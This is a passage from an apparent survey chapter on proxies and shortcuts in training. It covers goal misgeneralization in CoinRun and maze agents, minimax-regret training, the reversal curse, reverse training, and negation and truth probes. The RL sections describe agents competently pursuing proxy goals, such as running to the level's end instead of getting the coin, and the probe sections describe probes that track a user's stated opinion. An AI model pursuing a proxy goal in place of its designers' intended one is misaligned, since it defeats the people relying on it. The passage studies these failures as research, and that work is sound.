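In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) leave the large model's parameters unchanged. A second model rewrites each input to give the proxy different values, and the method takes a weighted average of the large model's predictions across these versions, much like averaging a classifier's outputs over rotations of an image. The researchers prove that the best predictor that ignores the proxy can be written as such an average. However, the right weights depend on the training data, and in general the trained model and unlabeled test inputs are not enough to determine them. Their practical method chooses among several weightings and performs nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the proxy is balanced across labels. The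 averaged predictions can therefore remain accurate after a proxy's correlation with the label shifts, without any change in what the model has learned.

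## Moving the reward in game levels: how many distinguishing examples are enough

Someone has to write each edit in a counterfactual text pair, but in a video game, software can move the object that earns the reward, and the reward moves with it. Games are therefore convenient for measuring how many distinguishing examples are needed to change what an agent pursues. In the experiments below, ordinary training needed distinguishing examples in roughly 1% to 10% of levels. Methods that search for the agent's failures usually needed fewer.

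### Running past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects in a level, usually with later rewards counted slightly less. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of the level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always beside a wall at the right end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still ran to the end and generally ignored the coin.

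This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent still acts capably in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead lack capability. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be under a simple reflex rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a policy that walked efficiently to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for one that mostly wandered at random after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

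Collecting the coin is weak evidence of seeking it, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where it was placed at random. A crude policy that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, and the difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In a replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

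The proxy is also easy to misidentify. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, instead describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The policy also learned a different proxy from the critic, the network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them.

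### Rare changes and narrow changes

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random across the whole level in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much less likely to miss it, and randomizing more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin's position evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. The positions came in steps of 10%, so the coin was probably short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. That is a much larger share than 2%, but the coin stayed within a small part of the level.

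Narrow changes worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the mouse became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

The results may differ because each game allows a different mixed strategy. In CoinRun, an agent can run right and grab any coin it comes close to. This works wherever the coin is, because the agent crosses the whole level anyway. In the maze game, a mouse can head for the corner and look for cheese once it arrives. This loses little time when the cheese is always in a small region around the corner, but it fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. An agent can therefore do well with coins in new positions while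 still mainly running right.

Training can also be usefully varied without moving the reward. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced monster-free periods and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. The short episodes had never rewarded agents for picking up shields, but they contained too few situations in which pursuing shields for their own sake would have greatly reduced the reward.

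### When pursuing the proxy is good enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze how rare such situations can be. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount $C$. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner". Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

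Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after training. Training rarely finds the best policy, so assume it may end at any policy whose average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. The paper's first theorem is that if $\alpha \le \epsilon$, training could end at a policy that pursues the proxy optimally after training and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return.

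Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of 1,000 training levels, $\alpha$ is 1%, and a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. A perfect mouse averages 1, so with a slack of 0.02 the corner-seeking mouse is good enough. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later levels, the same mouse averages 0.10.

The proof is the same calculation in general form. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

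Raising $\alpha$ to 5% lowers the corner-seeker's average to 0.95, which is no longer good enough. But a mouse that finds the cheese in 60% of the distinguishing levels and goes to the corner in the others averages 0.98, and it still passes. If $L$ is a policy's average loss on distinguishing levels, near-optimal training guarantees only that

$$\alpha L \le \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}.$$

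To guarantee a loss of at most 10% on those levels, $\alpha$ has to be ten times the slack, or 20% in this example. The loss can also be concentrated, so that the mouse does well with most cheese positions and fails completely with a few.

Without slack, any $\alpha$ above zero would rule out the corner-seeker, much as tiny noise determined the solution of the two-feature regression when both features predicted equally well. The theorem also concerns only what is possible, and the learning algorithm may favor the true goal anyway.

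### Choosing levels by regret

An alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what it could have achieved. The regret of a policy in a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{regret}(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

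where $\theta$ is a level. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only the 10 levels with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the rarity of those levels would no longer protect it.

The second theorem states that a policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\epsilon$ of the best return after training, on any distribution of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. The minimax optimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\epsilon$ of it has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the one the agent meets after training.

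This comes close to turning a penalty into a constraint, because the agent has to do well on rare levels too. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal under every distribution is an approximate minimax solution. The two conditions are therefore essentially the same requirement, and the hard part is finding a policy that meets it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

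- The adversary finds the worst distribution. If it only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The adversary's set of possible levels includes the situations the agent will later face.
- Designers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward in those levels is right.
- The agent sees everything relevant about the level. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy can avoid regret. The adversary can then keep choosing those levels, which leaves training little reason to fix smaller failures elsewhere.

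It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing return, because an adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy fails in such a maze, so regret is zero and the agent has nothing to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return, usually about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary levels.

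### What the experiments needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games, varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually shares a square with a dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

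Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mix. To keep agents from pursuing the proxy, it needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those percentages, agents still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy competently on distinguishing ones, so the failures weren't just a lack of skill.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more flexible version, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls but not the cheese, so ACCEL could multiply distinguishing levels only after finding some. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing. With exact knowledge of each level's best return,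 ACCEL worked in all three games even at 0.001%. When the edits could also move the cheese, it worked with no distinguishing levels in the original mix, but training took about twice as long.

The best return is rarely known exactly, so the practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

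A hypothetical example shows the failure. Suppose a level has three reachable chests, but the mouse collects keys and always opens just one chest. Its true regret is about 2, but its estimated regret is zero because it has never done better. If the mouse once opened three chests in another level and now averages 2.5, its estimated regret there is 0.5, so the adversary prefers that level. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the mouse is unlikely to get the lucky high score that would raise the estimate there. ACCEL's flexibility then seems to make the problem worse, because it produces more of the wrong levels.

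### Why the required share varies

The number of distinguishing examples needed depends partly on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marks the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in only one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels. Additional layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Similarly, in Jha and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, models needed far fewer distinguishing examples to learn an easy intended feature than a hard one.

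Training time also matters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the tradeoff between loss and complexity from singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. If the corner-seeker has a regret of 1 in every distinguishing level and 0 elsewhere, the difference in regret is $\alpha$. With a complexity difference of 5, as in the earlier example, the idealized Bayesian learner switches from the corner to the cheese after about 280 episodes at $\alpha = 10\%$, 4,200 at 1% and 55,000 at 0.1%. Those totals include about 28, 42 and 55 distinguishing episodes, so in this idealized picture their number matters much more than their share.

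Results from longer training in Cheese on a Dish roughly fit this. With a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing when extended from 200 million steps to as many as 1.5 billion. By then, the agent would have spent about 1.5 million steps in distinguishing levels, close to the 2 million it would get from a 1% share in a normal run. Lower shares still failed to match most regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps, but a 0.01% share, for example, gives only about 150,000 steps in distinguishing levels. The evidence is thin, with three runs per setting.

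Elliott and colleagues also trained a neural network on a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. The cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and in a random position in the others. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability, then to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. The agent went through these corner-seeking stages even though most of its levels were distinguishing, so stopping training early could produce an agent that still seeks the corner.

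### A learned goal or a wider set of handled situations

Success in most of these experiments is weaker evidence of a new goal than it looks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew their test levels from the same generator as the distinguishing levels used in training. An agent that does well on them may have learned to seek cheese, or may only have learned what to do in many more mazes.

A better test restricts where the cheese can go in the distinguishing training levels, then allows it anywhere during testing. Ordinary training did poorly whatever the size of the region. Regret-based methods sometimes did well, so what agents learned could extend beyond the positions used in training.

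Maps of individual agents show a more gradual change. For one agent from each training setup, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried 122 cheese positions. Higher values of $\alpha$ and better training methods increased the proportion of positions the agent could handle, but some agents still had blind spots. If training had switched the goal from the corner to the cheese, the agent should perform about equally well wherever the mouse knows how to go. Instead, the improvement was patchy. It looks more as if training gradually added to the positions the agent could handle, although some blind spots may be failures of navigation.

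Moving the reward also doesn't rule out proxies that move with it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so location was no longer a useful proxy. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the agent couldn't have learned which the designer wanted from a yellow line, wherever it was placed.

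Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colors and shapes, one object per maze. They then tested which object each agent chose in all 276 pairs formed from 24 objects, some with a color or shape that never appeared in training. For each agent, they fitted a single ranking of the objects to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the ranking correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Nothing in training required consistent choices between objects, so this is fairly good evidence that the agents had learned something like a goal.

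However, the agents had mostly learned to value individual features of the target. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will favor in a new setting. An agent that finds a red cross wherever it is placed may have learned to seek crosses in general.

When Brown and Young trained agents on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted. This suggests that adding new levels late in training may leave an old goal partly in place. But the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so they did not discourage the old preference. Distinguishing levels would discourage it directly, so they might remove it more effectively.

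### Getting the reward right on the added levels

All these methods depend on correct rewards in the added levels. Providing them is trivial in CoinRun, because the game detects when the agent touches the coin. In more realistic tasks, a designer's reward is often least reliable in unusual situations, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge.

Selecting levels by regret could amplify such errors, because the method that is best at finding rare distinguishing levels would also be very good at finding rare mistakes in the reward. Suppose a bug in one level in 10,000 rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. Under ordinary training, a mouse that always seeks the cheese loses only 0.0001 on average, so the bug hardly matters. But the mouse's measured regret in that level is 1, the maximum, so an accurate adversary would choose that level again and again.

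Regret-based selection can't find a distinction that its levels never contain. For example, an editor that only moves walls and cheese will never produce a red line beside a yellow gem. Shah and colleagues consider the need to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety a core difficulty with relying on more diverse training data. With regret-based selection, the designer doesn't have to name the proxy, but someone still has to define a set of levels in which the proxy can fail.

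Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce the need for correct rewards. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared CoinRun levels where the reward was known with unlabeled recordings from 50 levels where the coin had moved. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an example image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. When it pursued the average of both candidates, which required no human choice, it collected the coin in 65.4%. With this method, a person makes a single judgment instead of providing a reward for every new level, but can choose the intended goal only if the algorithm has proposed it.

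## Restating and negating facts in language-model training data

Rewording a sentence doesn't change the fact it expresses, so a language model trained on several wordings should ideally learn the fact and not just the sentences. Models do this only partly. Varied wordings can determine whether a model can answer questions about a fact at all, but a model trained on even 30 wordings that mention two things in the same order doesn't learn to recall them in the opposite order. Negated sentences raise a different problem, because a model can treat a statement and its negation as opposites without tracking which one is true.

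### One biography or five

Studying how language models learn facts from internet text is difficult because the text may already contain the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program wrote a biography for each person with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

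The researchers pretrained a small language model on all the biographies, training it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies per person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
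| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in random orders | 96.6% |

Trained on a single biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but rarely answer questions about it. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and got 33% of those right. A larger model and more than a thousand passes over the data didn't help.

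### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the employer probe was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from the whole preceding text, such as the combination of a particular birth date and university. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right from the first position, when the text had mentioned only the person's name.

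In a fixed-order biography, the text before a fact acts as a proxy for the person. "Born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT" identifies Anya as well as her name does, so a model can predict her employer equally well from those details during training. The proxy fails when a question gives only her name. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer directly after the name, before the birth date and university appear. These biographies are distinguishing examples that make the name the only reliable clue.

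Another probe predicted the attributes from the model's activations for a name alone, without a biography. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the other probe's results well.

The effect also spread to people who had only one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied, shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written in a more natural style by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra biographies changed how the model stored facts about people in general, at least in text of a similar form, rather than only improving its English.

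The timing of the questions also matters. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. However, 80% of the training entries were questions, which is very different from how companies normally train language models.

Later work has mostly confirmed that wording should vary. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the invented biographies and treats varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than memorizing sentences. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that further pretraining on a small set of documents is ineffective, so it first uses a language model to expand them into a larger synthetic set.

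The model that writes the paraphrases doesn't need to be strong. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025), GPT-4o's paraphrases helped Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, no more than its own did. In *KItCAT* (2026), accuracy kept improving with more paraphrases, and the best results came from combining them with training that corrupts part of the input. But *AFCS* (2026) cautions that a model may fail to store or retrieve a fact even when synthetic text covers it.

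### Why paraphrases don't teach the reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The name always came before the description in 30 facts and after it in another 30. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

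When the questions followed the order used in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50.0% of the facts that put the name first, and the right name for 96.7% of those that put the description first. When the questions reversed that order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. Asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it didn't give "Daphne Barrington" a higher probability than a random name from the data. Enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples made no difference.

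The training loss explains a lot of this. For a sentence "A is B", a model that predicts text from left to right has the loss

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(\text{is}\mid A) - \log p(B\mid A\text{ is}).$$

The reversed question depends on $p(A\mid B\text{ is})$, which does not appear in this sum. A language model computes the probability of A given B and the probability of B given A from different inputs, and nothing in training forces them to agree. If it calculated both from a single table of facts, raising one would normally raise the other. Paraphrases that keep the name first only add terms of the same kind to the sum, so a model that can recall the fact in only one direction can fit all 30 just as well as a model that can recall it in both.

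GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, but it has trouble reversing facts that it has to recall from training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. Given the names of those parents, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is more tentative because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

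A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. "Paris is a city in France" doesn't imply that any given city in France is Paris, so a model that learned to reverse every sentence would make new errors. The invented facts avoid this issue because each description fits only one person.

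### Training on reversed text

If the missing direction never appears in the loss, the obvious remedy is to add it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with its order reversed. They compared four ways of reversing it:

- reversing all the tokens
- reversing all the words
- reversing the words but keeping names intact, as in "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington"
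- cutting the text into segments of random length and reversing the order of the segments

The reversed copy requires the model to predict the director's name from the film's title, although it is not proper English. The method works if the model can then use this association in ordinary sentences.

Keeping names intact was important when reversing text. On an artificial task with made-up code words, ordinary training scored 0% on reversed questions, although half of the pairs appeared in both directions. Reversing the order of all words, including those within names, gave 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five. Reversing the text but keeping names intact gave 100% at every name length. A model that learns a name only backwards apparently struggles to produce it forwards.

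The table shows how well a Llama model with 7 billion parameters could reverse the invented celebrity facts after fine-tuning.

| Training text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary and reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary and reversed, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact did little for descriptions, which are long phrases that word reversal still scrambles. Random segments sometimes keep a whole description together.

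The method also failed when a question gave only part of what preceded the name in the reversed text. Models trained on reversed biographies could name a person from all six attributes about 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. There are only 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so some people share one, but a model with perfect recall should still score about 52%. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the failure to the name coming near the end of a reversed biography, which leads the model to link it to all the attributes jointly. The fixed-order biographies caused the same problem in the other direction.

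Reversed text had a smaller effect in general pretraining. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a model trained on two trillion ordinary tokens. Given a parent's name, the reverse-trained model named the celebrity child within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, versus 3.9% for the ordinary model. Both scores are low, partly because the models were small.

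### One fact or two entries

Besides using reversed text, one can train the missing direction by having a model fill in blanks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns this way, could reverse about 80% of the invented facts that put the name first, while Llama could reverse none. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about the invented celebrity facts from near zero to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3, a newer model that predicts text from left to right.

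The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on the celebrity facts and on the two other datasets where they ran this test. The models therefore had to be trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence, and hiding only other parts wasn't enough.

Even after successful training, a fact and its reverse did not seem to share a representation. In both models, the activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the same shift in activations would turn any fact into its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish this shift from the difference between two unrelated facts. In BERT, the probe mostly could not distinguish it from the difference between two facts about the same subject. This suggests that each model stored a fact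 and its reverse as separate entries, although a nonlinear link remains possible.

Augmenting some people's data in the celebrity biographies made facts about others easier to retrieve, but showing a model many facts in both directions doesn't similarly help it reverse other facts. In one of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets, 19,800 facts appeared in both directions, and ordinary next-token training still left the model unable to reverse the remaining 200. The difference may be that a single biography already trains the model to produce attributes after a name, so better storage is enough to answer a question, while a fact stated in one direction gives the model no practice in the other.

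### A statement and its negation

A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. If $p(s)$ is the probability that a model assigns to statement $s$ being true, then the probabilities should satisfy

$$p(s) + p(\text{not } s) = 1.$$

A model that gives "Havana is the capital of Cuba" a probability of 0.9 should give "Havana is not the capital of Cuba" a probability of 0.1.

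These are probabilities of truth, which differ from the probabilities of the next word. Many words could follow "The capital of Cuba is not", so the probability of "Havana" there has no simple relation to its probability without the "not". "Havana" should at least be much less likely after the "not", but Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding by Understanding Not* that BERT often fills in "Havana" in both cases.

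Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the condition to search for information about truth inside a model. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no correct answers. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it creates one text that ends in "Yes", $x^+$, and another that ends in "No", $x^-$. The language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations. Every $x^+$ ends in the same word, so they subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately to remove this obvious difference. They then train a linear probe to turn the activations for each text into a probability $p$ that its answer is true, using the loss

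$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The squared difference is the consistency condition, turned into a penalty. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time. The other term prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. The probe apparently relied on information that the misleading prompt didn't affect.

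Training adjusts only the probe, so the method cannot make the language model more consistent or truthful. It is relevant here because it isolates the consistency condition, with no other training signal to help identify the truth.

### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

The loss is zero whenever one answer in each pair has probability 1 and the other has probability 0, regardless of which is which. With $n$ questions, all $2^n$ ways of choosing the answers have zero loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that, for any feature that splits questions into two groups, a probe that answers "yes" for one group and "no" for the other is optimal.

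Suppose every question comes with the user's opinion. A user who agrees with a statement disagrees with its negation, so "the user agrees" satisfies the consistency condition just as well as "this is true". In the table, each pair of numbers gives a probe's probabilities for the answers "Yes" and "No".

| Question | Correct answer | User's opinion | Truth probe | User probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
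| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Havana the capital of Cuba? | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, although the user probe is wrong on half of them. The user's opinion differs from the truth on the middle two questions, but without labels for the correct answers, these questions can't raise either probe's loss. Adding more questions of this kind would not help distinguish the probes.

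The user probe can have the lower loss, because a model may be uncertain about the facts but easily detect an opinion stated in the prompt. If the truth probe gives true answers 0.8 and false ones 0.1, its loss on each question is $(0.8-0.9)^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. If the user probe gives 0.99 to answers that match the stated opinion and 0.01 to those that don't, its loss is 0.0001, so training favors the user probe.

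A designer who anticipates this proxy can add a second condition by presenting each question once with a user who says yes and once with a user who says no, and penalizing the probe for giving different answers. The user probe would then receive the largest possible penalty. But a probe for "most people believe this" would still satisfy both conditions, since one user's opinion doesn't change what most people believe.

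Farquhar and colleagues found that, in practice, probes can learn such proxies rather than the intended feature. They had the language model Chinchilla classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with the irrelevant word "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

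In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt made this more likely by describing Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and for a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to state her opinion even more emphatically to get this result. The experiment shows that a probe can satisfy the condition very well without tracking the truth, even when the activations also contain information about the right answer. Because the prompts emphasized Alice's opinion so strongly, the experiment doesn't show that probes will usually find someone's opinion.

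The condition may contribute little even when the method works. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that taking the main direction of variation between the "Yes" and "No" activations works 97–98% as well. This suggests the method finds whatever stands out most. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is the answer word, but the next most prominent one need not be truth.

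### Lowering the probability of the negated fact

Another approach is to train the language model itself on negated sentences. Hosseini and colleagues used grammatical rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia, then trained BERT to give a lower probability to the word that would make the negated sentence contradict the original. If that word is $w$, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - p(w \mid \text{context})\big).$$

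Unlikelihood training penalizes BERT for assigning a high probability $p$ to a word that should not complete the sentence. The loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 2.3 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.1 at $p = 0.1$. The context includes the original sentence because a negated sentence isn't necessarily false on its own. After "Humans have a rational soul", "soul" is a poor way to complete "Humans do not have a rational ...", whether or not humans have souls. In half of the examples the sentence was not negated, and a second loss kept BERT's predictions close to those it made before this training.

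The researchers tested the model on negated fill-in-the-blank facts from four datasets, without giving it the original sentence as context. On average, the share of blanks it filled with the word from the original fact fell from about 9% to 4%, while its accuracy on ordinary facts stayed the same. For "iOS is not developed by", BERT's top answer changed from Apple to Microsoft.

This is much weaker than satisfying the consistency condition, because the loss lowers the probability of a single word after "not" and does not require the model to treat the statement and its negation as opposites. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, warn that a model can get a perfect score on this test by answering at random whenever a sentence contains a negation.

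Their own results illustrate how misleading the test can be. After one kind of training, RoBERTa-large's error rate on negated facts from a large dataset fell from 14.3% to 0.8%, but its accuracy on the ordinary versions of these facts also fell, from 15.5% to 3.7%. Much of the apparent improvement could have come from the model getting worse at recalling the facts.

### Training on contradictions in context

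Rezaei and Blanco aimed instead to teach models how negation affects the meaning of a passage. In their more successful task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second really follows the first. For example, "It didn't display any images" could follow "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" could not. They created the wrong continuations by adding or removing a negation, and trained models on up to a million of the resulting pairs.

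Rezaei and Blanco added negations to as many sentences as they removed them from, so "not" did not become a proxy for contradiction the way it had in the counterfactual inference data. Because a wrong continuation is as likely to lack a negation as to contain one, the model has to consider the preceding sentence. Adding and removing negations together also worked better than doing only one or the other.

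They tested the models on CondaQA, which asks the same question about a passage and three edited versions of it. One version paraphrases the negated sentence, another changes what the negation applies to, and the third removes the negation. A model that ignores negation may get some of these right by luck but is unlikely to get all four. The share of question groups answered entirely correctly rose from 2.4% to 17.6% for RoBERTa-base and from 29.6% to 34.0% for RoBERTa-large. This version of RoBERTa-large also kept its accuracy on ordinary facts.

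These gains are better evidence of learning about negation than the fill-in-the-blank results, because random answers would not produce them and the questions differ from the training task. CondaQA also contains more than 200 expressions of negation, whereas the training data reversed only "not", "n't" and "never". The better model still failed on about two thirds of the groups. Both models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence of how much this training would help current models.

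### Training on what a statement implies

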